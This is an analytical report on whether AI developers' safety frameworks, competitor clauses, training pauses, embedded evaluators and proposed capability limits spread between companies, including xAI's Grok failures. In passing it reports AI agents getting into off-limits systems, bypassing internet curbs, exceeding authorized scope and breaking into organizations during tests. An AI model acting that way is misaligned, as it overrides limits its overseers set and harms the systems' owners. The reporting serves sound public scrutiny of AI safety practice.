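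Some parts of the companies' safety frameworks seem to reflect government influence. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It couldn't have copied this from Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, because neither had a threshold for it. But in July, the European Union had published a code of practice that lists manipulation among the risks developers should assess. Google researchers had studied AI persuasion before then, so the code may only have helped them persuade the company to add it.

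Anthropic promised not to use its contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. This should appeal to the recruits who, in Amodei's account, spread good practices between companies. But Stelling and colleagues found this promise in no other framework. Rivals may have similar policies in other documents, though the experts on the Future of Life Institute panel criticized Meta for doing the opposite by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

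Neither explanation fits every company. DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with American developers but have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu signed but still had no published framework in the institute's 2026 index. The commitments were voluntary, with no fines for companies that ignored them.

Laws have since made frameworks harder to avoid. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The code, as quoted by METR, requires the risk levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The institute reports that all five frontier developers published or updated fuller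 frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta added provisions on loss of control, which its first framework left out and which both the EU code and the California law cover.

Anthropic, by contrast, responded to the law in December 2025 by publishing a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its existing voluntary policy. If they are right, the law required less of Anthropic than the company's own policy did, while pushing Meta to add something new. A legal minimum should work roughly this way when companies start with different safety practices.

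The minimum is still fairly weak. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A lawsuit or scandal could cost far more than the fine. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can satisfy the EU code by sending its framework to officials without publishing it, so rivals and recruits may have nothing to read or copy.

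Developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore probably influenced Meta twice, first as a model for the commitments governments sought in Seoul and later as a model for legal requirements. Amodei can reasonably claim credit for that influence, though the slower companies adopted much of this approach only after two summits and a change in the law.

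## Did competition weaken written commitments?

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, so a commitment matters most when it becomes hard to keep. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all reserved some right to do less on safety if their rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

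A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or make them conditional, because of what rivals do. Anthropic had one from the start, but according to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause is a footnote that applies if a rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

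Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI set the most demanding conditions for relaxing its safety requirements in response to a rival. Under its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

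When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore make a weaker safeguard look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause, and the rival's influence would be less visible.

These clauses rest on a reasonable argument that refusing to help an attacker protects fewer people when a rival's model will give the same help. Refusing still protects some people, though, because the rival may fix its model later, and a second model with weak safeguards gives attackers another way to get help.

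### How following a rival can lower standards

Suppose Firm A and Firm B both have safeguards that score 80 out of 100. A's policy lets it relax its safeguards as long as it stays one point ahead of B. B is willing to fall ten points behind A, but no further, because its customers would object.

| Step | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 |
| B cuts costs | 80 | 70 |
| A follows | 71 | 70 |
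| B cuts again | 71 | 61 |
| A follows | 62 | 61 |
| B cuts again | 62 | 52 |
| A follows | 53 | 52 |

A never breaks its policy and is always at least as careful as B, but its safeguards end up weaker than B's were after B first cut them.

The same link can also raise standards. If B wanted to beat A by ten points to win a government contract, and A had promised to match any better safeguard, B would raise its safeguards to 90 and A would follow. But stronger safeguards cost more money, so a company has more reason to use a permission to cut than to interpret a promise to match broadly. It also has to know how strong its rival's safeguards are. If A underestimates B's by five points, it can cut too far while believing it is still ahead.

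OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts would help with that mistake. Its limit on overall risk could stop the cuts early, depending on what OpenAI compares each cut with. In the example, A loses 27 points, but only nine at a time, so each cut might look small compared with the one before.

An unconditional minimum works better. If A promised never to go below 65, B would stop at 55. A law that applied the same minimum to both firms would stop B at 65 and A at 66.

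### Shorter tests and late system cards

Developers can also weaken a commitment without rewriting it, by testing less or publishing late. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. It launched the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and published the system card 87 days later, on 8 August.

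The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

OpenAI gave the same reason in its new framework, published within days of that report. It wrote that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check the results. Automation can make a short test as good as a long one for dangers that researchers already know how to measure. It helps less with finding capabilities that nobody has thought to test for, which testers are more likely to discover if they have extra weeks with a model.

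OpenAI released its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 and the tool's system card on 25 February. That April it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model and that experimental releases came before full documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

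Both companies did better with later flagship models. OpenAI published system cards with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and with GPT-5 in August, and Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks with Gemini 3 Pro in November. The earlier lapses look more like companies putting launch dates ahead of documentation than like a steady decline. Criticism probably helped, because a missing system card is one of the few safety failures that outsiders can see.

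### OpenAI's framework moved both ways

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as the company no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that the framework covers only sudden or irreversible harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and that it would deal with manipulation through its usage rules and investigations.

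OpenAI also borrowed from competitors in the same revision. In the footnotes, it cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for which dangers to track. The revision therefore contains a good example of emulation, along with a competitor clause and a narrower list of dangers.

OpenAI later published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's and the European Union's requirements. This framework includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. Whether or not rivalry pushed persuasion out of the voluntary framework, legal duties help explain why OpenAI now has a public document that covers it.

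OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might already be Critical in cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 framework while confirming that Astra was at the Critical level.

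OpenAI's safeguards nevertheless became stricter. Its most capable training runs must now include a form of monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost, The Next Web reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company says its new requirements slow its releases. An accident prompted much of this, since OpenAI dates the changes from the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the old framework in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

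### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

In Version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause if capabilities outran safeguards, and set detailed rules for any model that needed level 3 protections before they were ready. Anthropic could use an equally reliable temporary substitute, such as blocking certain answers. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's parameters if the missing protection was against theft. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the level 3 standard.

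Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it now only recommends security strong enough to keep a state from stealing models, which the old policy would have required at higher capability levels. It also now only recommends making a strong argument that a model able to automate AI research won't cause a catastrophe.

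Anthropic must still delay development in some situations involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Version 3.0 requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
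| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good, as far as it can tell |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A rival is close and has weak safeguards | No delay |

The last row describes what people fear when they worry about a race to the bottom. Anthropic might also end up there because it can't easily see a rival's unreleased models, so it may lack the clear evidence that would oblige it to wait. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company has that freedom.

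In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as public but not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. These reports cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from competitors, it must compare their safeguards with its own, and both its board and its independent trust must approve the report.

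Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its findings. Anthropic says version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, lets the trust request such a review in other cases and approve the choice of reviewer. This is an improvement because the company's managers no longer decide alone who checks their work.

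### Rivalry or an unworkable promise?

Anthropic blames competition for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic loosened its promise because of a race it expected, as the game theory predicts for a company that thinks the finish is near.

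The timing also supports this reading. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said it was getting harder to be confident. Two weeks later the new policy dropped the threshold. Anthropic still examined the danger, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it had removed a requirement that it might soon have had to meet.

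On the other reading, Anthropic replaced a promise it couldn't keep with duties it could. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year. The Pentagon dispute of the same month is therefore unlikely to have been the cause. He acknowledged that people had easily gotten the impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post objected that the old promise was worded as unconditional, and that if it depended on rivals, Anthropic could have said so.

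GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the footnote had made the promise conditional. They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could require expensive security or a halt. Version 3.0 lets the company report a high risk and continue. That should make its reports more honest, but also less useful to anyone who wanted them to force a halt.

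The strongest fact on this side is that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Every requirement in the old policy was conditional in principle, because the footnote applied to all of them. The new policy has a few promises that don't depend on what rivals do. These work like the minimum of 65 in the two-firm example, but they are modest and mostly cover things Anthropic was already doing.

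It is less clear whether the new duties are easier to check. Outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appears on time, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic has a "significant lead" or whether its safety argument is strong. The old policy also had some exact rules, such as a three-month deadline for a set of tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing those tests three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. By April 2026 it had met two roadmap goals: launching some ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals are checkable, but starting a project doesn't make a model secure, and Anthropic gave up its data retention rule later that year when customers objected.

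Rivalry better explains which promises Anthropic dropped, since they were the ones that could have made it lose its lead. The view that the old promise was unworkable explains why Anthropic disclosed more at the same time, since a company that only wanted to move faster had little reason to do so. Anthropic also credits the old promise with forcing it to do difficult safety work, and GovAI notes how much effort the level 3 protections took. A promise can therefore be useful even if the company would eventually break it, as long as its staff believe the deadline is real.

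If competition keeps any one company from being careful alone, the obvious remedy is a rule for all of them. GovAI thought that by this logic Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and that the race was "their fault". He argued that it might never have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

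## When one developer holds back, do its rivals follow?

Anthropic's current policy doesn't require the company to delay a dangerous model while a close rival has weak safeguards, but in autumn 2026 it delayed its next training run anyway. This is an example of costly restraint, which means holding back a model, feature or training run despite losing revenue or a lead over rivals. Costly restraint is a stricter test of the race to the top than a published framework.

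The table pairs each case from 2026 with the nearest later step by a rival, whether or not one caused the other.

| What the developer held back | When | Nearest later step by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: its Mythos model | February to June | OpenAI limits Astra's cyber abilities on 1 September, and Google limits access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August | Anthropic announces a partial pause on 31 August |
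| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | From late September | Anthropic discloses a training delay on 26 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | None known |
| Google: wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | None known |
| Anthropic: training of its next model | November to January 2027 | None known by 1 December |
| Anthropic: use of a new model to build its successor | 14 days per model | None known by 1 December |

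### Limiting who can use a model

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Other leading developers have since limited access to powerful models. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber abilities. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

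Both companies could have learned from Anthropic that a developer can announce a model without offering it to everyone. But OpenAI also had its own test results to act on, and a developer that limits a release gives up fairly little revenue, because it can still sell to customers it trusts. A limited release may even suit a company short of computing power.

Google doesn't seem to have held back for long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon, which Google ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reposts other sites' articles, so it is a weak source for these dates. If the dates are right, Google was releasing a frontier model about every ten days while OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their own delays.

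### Pauses after accidents

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The two-week pause affected the training that prepares models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

In late September OpenAI went further and stopped other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but didn't estimate that cost. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents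 had got into or probed systems that were off limits to them.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. This presumably cost OpenAI some sales. But business customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions either, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision.

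Anthropic seemed to follow OpenAI's first pause within two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. But Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests, so it would have had good reason to stop even if OpenAI had carried on.

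Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's parameters and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). According to the Associated Press, Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

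Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from training and running its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report. This may set the company back more than the pretraining delay, because the employees won't necessarily return to their previous work in January. Small-scale research on the next model continued.

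Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside researchers at METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025.

Anthropic gives up less under the 14-day rule. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as an experimental first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

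Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks. If the new one would make their work 20% faster, they lose less than three days' progress at the old speed by waiting. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days' progress. The rule therefore sets research back most when a new model would speed it up most, which is also when people most need time to study the model.

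Customers could still buy new Anthropic products. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, but it has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. As Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision.

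A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explained why a worried company might slow down without stopping. Suppose its managers think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but a 60% chance if a rival does. Dropping out would then make a good outcome less likely. A short delay that keeps the company near the front could still be worthwhile, but by the same reasoning the company would not wait much longer than its rivals.

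Google, xAI and Meta don't appear to have matched the delay. They had only a day to respond to Amodei's essay before the start of December, but they could have learned of the decision earlier. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a new model's pretraining by more than a month.

### Can anyone check a delay?

Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date, and they won't see training begin. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for the plan and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. One LessWrong commenter suspected "safety-washing". If Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models, it might have planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

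The prospectus offers some reassurance, because a company that makes false statements to investors can face legal action. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. On LessWrong, one reader expected an employee to expose a fake delay, and another thought Anthropic wouldn't risk its reputation for such a small gain. These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they don't rule out a delay that made very little difference to Anthropic.

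An evaluator inside the company could do better. If Anthropic shared its training schedule with the evaluator in advance, the evaluator could later check whether the run started late and how the company used the spare computing power. The evaluator could also check usage records to see whether researchers used a new model during its first 14 days. Some cases would still be difficult, such as an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable.

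Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for inside access on safety grounds. Outside testers have often seen only a finished model, shortly before release. According to Apollo, an AI safety organization, such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### A quick promise and a slow delivery

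In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, joint work by industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and international coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He too promised evaluators "employee-like access". That promise required almost nothing of OpenAI that day, whereas matching a six-week delay would have required it to stop work.

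Anthropic began giving METR this access 33 days later (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI took 65 days to announce a first phase with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, for four agreed questions |
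| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with employees it hasn't approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

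The details come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

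Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

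Anthropic hasn't given every evaluator the same freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower assignment and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic then became more flexible.

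Google DeepMind had been trying a different form of outside testing since August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this pilot, which uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks. The pilot began before Anthropic's pledge and doesn't place assessors inside the company. Meta and xAI don't appear to have admitted any embedded evaluators by the start of December.

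### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a way for developers to hold back together. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues for common limits on model capabilities until safety techniques improve. He suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*ᵢ, then over *N* tokens its log-perplexity is

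−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

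He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better. For example, they might need a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

Publishing these scores showed competitors how far OpenAI had progressed. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures justified revealing this. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had similar standards. They want rules that don't put a more cautious developer at a disadvantage, which suggests they don't expect rivals to match OpenAI's caution voluntarily.

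Microsoft soon followed with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, similar to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could make this comparison because OpenAI let it use the same test set and both companies tokenize text the same way. Microsoft also risked less, since a limit near 0.70 would stop OpenAI long before it stopped Microsoft.

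Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Anthropic hadn't published its own scores, though Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. Securities law may have kept Anthropic from publishing them, because its stock offering put it in a "quiet period" until 14 December.

Other developers' scores would be harder to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0, although neither is better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text, which would remove this difference. Developers would also need a common test set. OpenAI's comes from its internal code, so outsiders can't check the results.

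A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later training, including training to reason step by step. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more dangerous.

Some text is impossible to predict, so a model can't reach a score of zero, and no one knows the lowest score it could reach. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Pachocki acknowledges that small changes near the minimum could bring large gains in ability, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit. He hasn't proposed a number for the first limit.

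### What made developers hold back

The timing suggests that developers' own accidents caused most of the expensive pauses. OpenAI stopped training after its agents caused trouble, and Anthropic paused its riskier training after disclosing break-ins by its models. If a rival's example were enough to cause a pause, developers with no recent accidents of their own would sometimes have paused when a rival did.

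Anthropic's training delay is the best candidate for a case of one developer following another's restraint. It became public a month after OpenAI's September pause, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. But he doesn't credit OpenAI either, and Anthropic had been dealing with break-ins by its own models since July. Google's releases in October and November, if Freedom Bunker reported them correctly, are evidence against either company's example having a strong effect.

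Government pressure better explains the spread of outside evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to independent assessments, although the accord is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, in the same week that California sued the company over what the state called a "loss of control". Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier promise to match Anthropic.

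Still, Altman made that promise in response to Amodei, 17 days before the accord. Anthropic's example therefore probably influenced what OpenAI promised. The accord and the lawsuit gave OpenAI more reason to deliver something. The accord doesn't explain the training delays, because it sets no limit on speed.

Both Altman and Amodei now want limits that apply to their competitors. Altman and Brockman propose standards that developers would agree on among themselves, but Diario TI notes that the two don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants a law that would let an agency extend the 60-to-90-day wait he proposes and block training that fails safety standards. Only Amodei's plan would give anyone the power to make Google or xAI slow down if they refused.

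## How challengers and new entrants behaved

A challenger has less reputation to lose than a leader and can win users by refusing fewer requests. xAI has often behaved as that reasoning predicts. Meta also trails the leaders, but in 2026 it published a long and fairly candid account of its model's safety. Chinese developers have published much less, so most of what outsiders know about their safeguards comes from government tests.

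### xAI

Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he founded xAI in 2023. Yet the company launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI later published a card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had hesitated to criticize a competitor, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic conceded that OpenAI and Google had also published late, but said they at least tested their models before release and xAI did not. Futurism reports that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it false that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right because xAI had not published a card.

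The day before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, but later blamed other instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. Willison (2025) quotes a programmer who objected that changing a few instructions can't push other companies' models this far, which suggests that xAI had also trained Grok more loosely. Willison thought xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. But less than a week after the posts, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

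A worse failure followed in December 2025, when xAI gave all users a tool for making and editing images, and people used it to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that within weeks Grok had posted millions of sexualized images on X, more than 20,000 of them depicting children, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. A month earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had listed filters against requests for child sexual abuse material, but readers could evidently learn little from that model's card about what the company's image tool would do.

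Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reports that Virginia's attorney general accuses xAI of removing standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. This is almost exactly the strategy theory predicts for a challenger, but it is an allegation in a lawsuit. xAI calls such sexual content abhorrent and says it promptly tightened its protections. HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post* summarizes an investigation in which former employees described a shift towards maximizing use of Grok. xAI relaxed its filters on sexual content while its safety team had only a few members, and use of Grok rose.

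Governments reacted more strongly than customers. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI then limited image generation to paying users, which Virginia says merely made the abuse profitable. In mid-January the company blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters found in February that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when told that the subjects hadn't consented. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had gathered its evidence by October but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still unfinished in December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a critical test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

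SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since called it SpaceXAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence. xAI's safety documents have improved under these names. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is a good example of a challenger borrowing a leader's technique. It describes training the model to reason about a refusal policy and cites OpenAI's deliberative alignment paper as similar in spirit.

It is less certain whether SpaceXAI publishes its model cards on time. In the trade report *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, Park (2026) says that Grok 4.5 came out in July without a model card. SpaceXAI has published one, but if Park is right, it was late again. In the card, SpaceXAI advertises "non-intrusive safeguards" and says it doesn't restrict any legitimate use.

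SpaceXAI makes a similar case for Grok 4.6, its August model. It reports that, in a set of biology tests, the model refused 59.2% of the tasks designed to test for misuse and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in the comparison scored above 50% on both. Biologists whose routine requests are often refused might prefer this balance, but the model also failed to refuse about two in five of the misuse tasks.

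### Meta

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to its open-weight Llama 4 models, as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The same day, it replaced its safety framework with a version that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls more rigorous.

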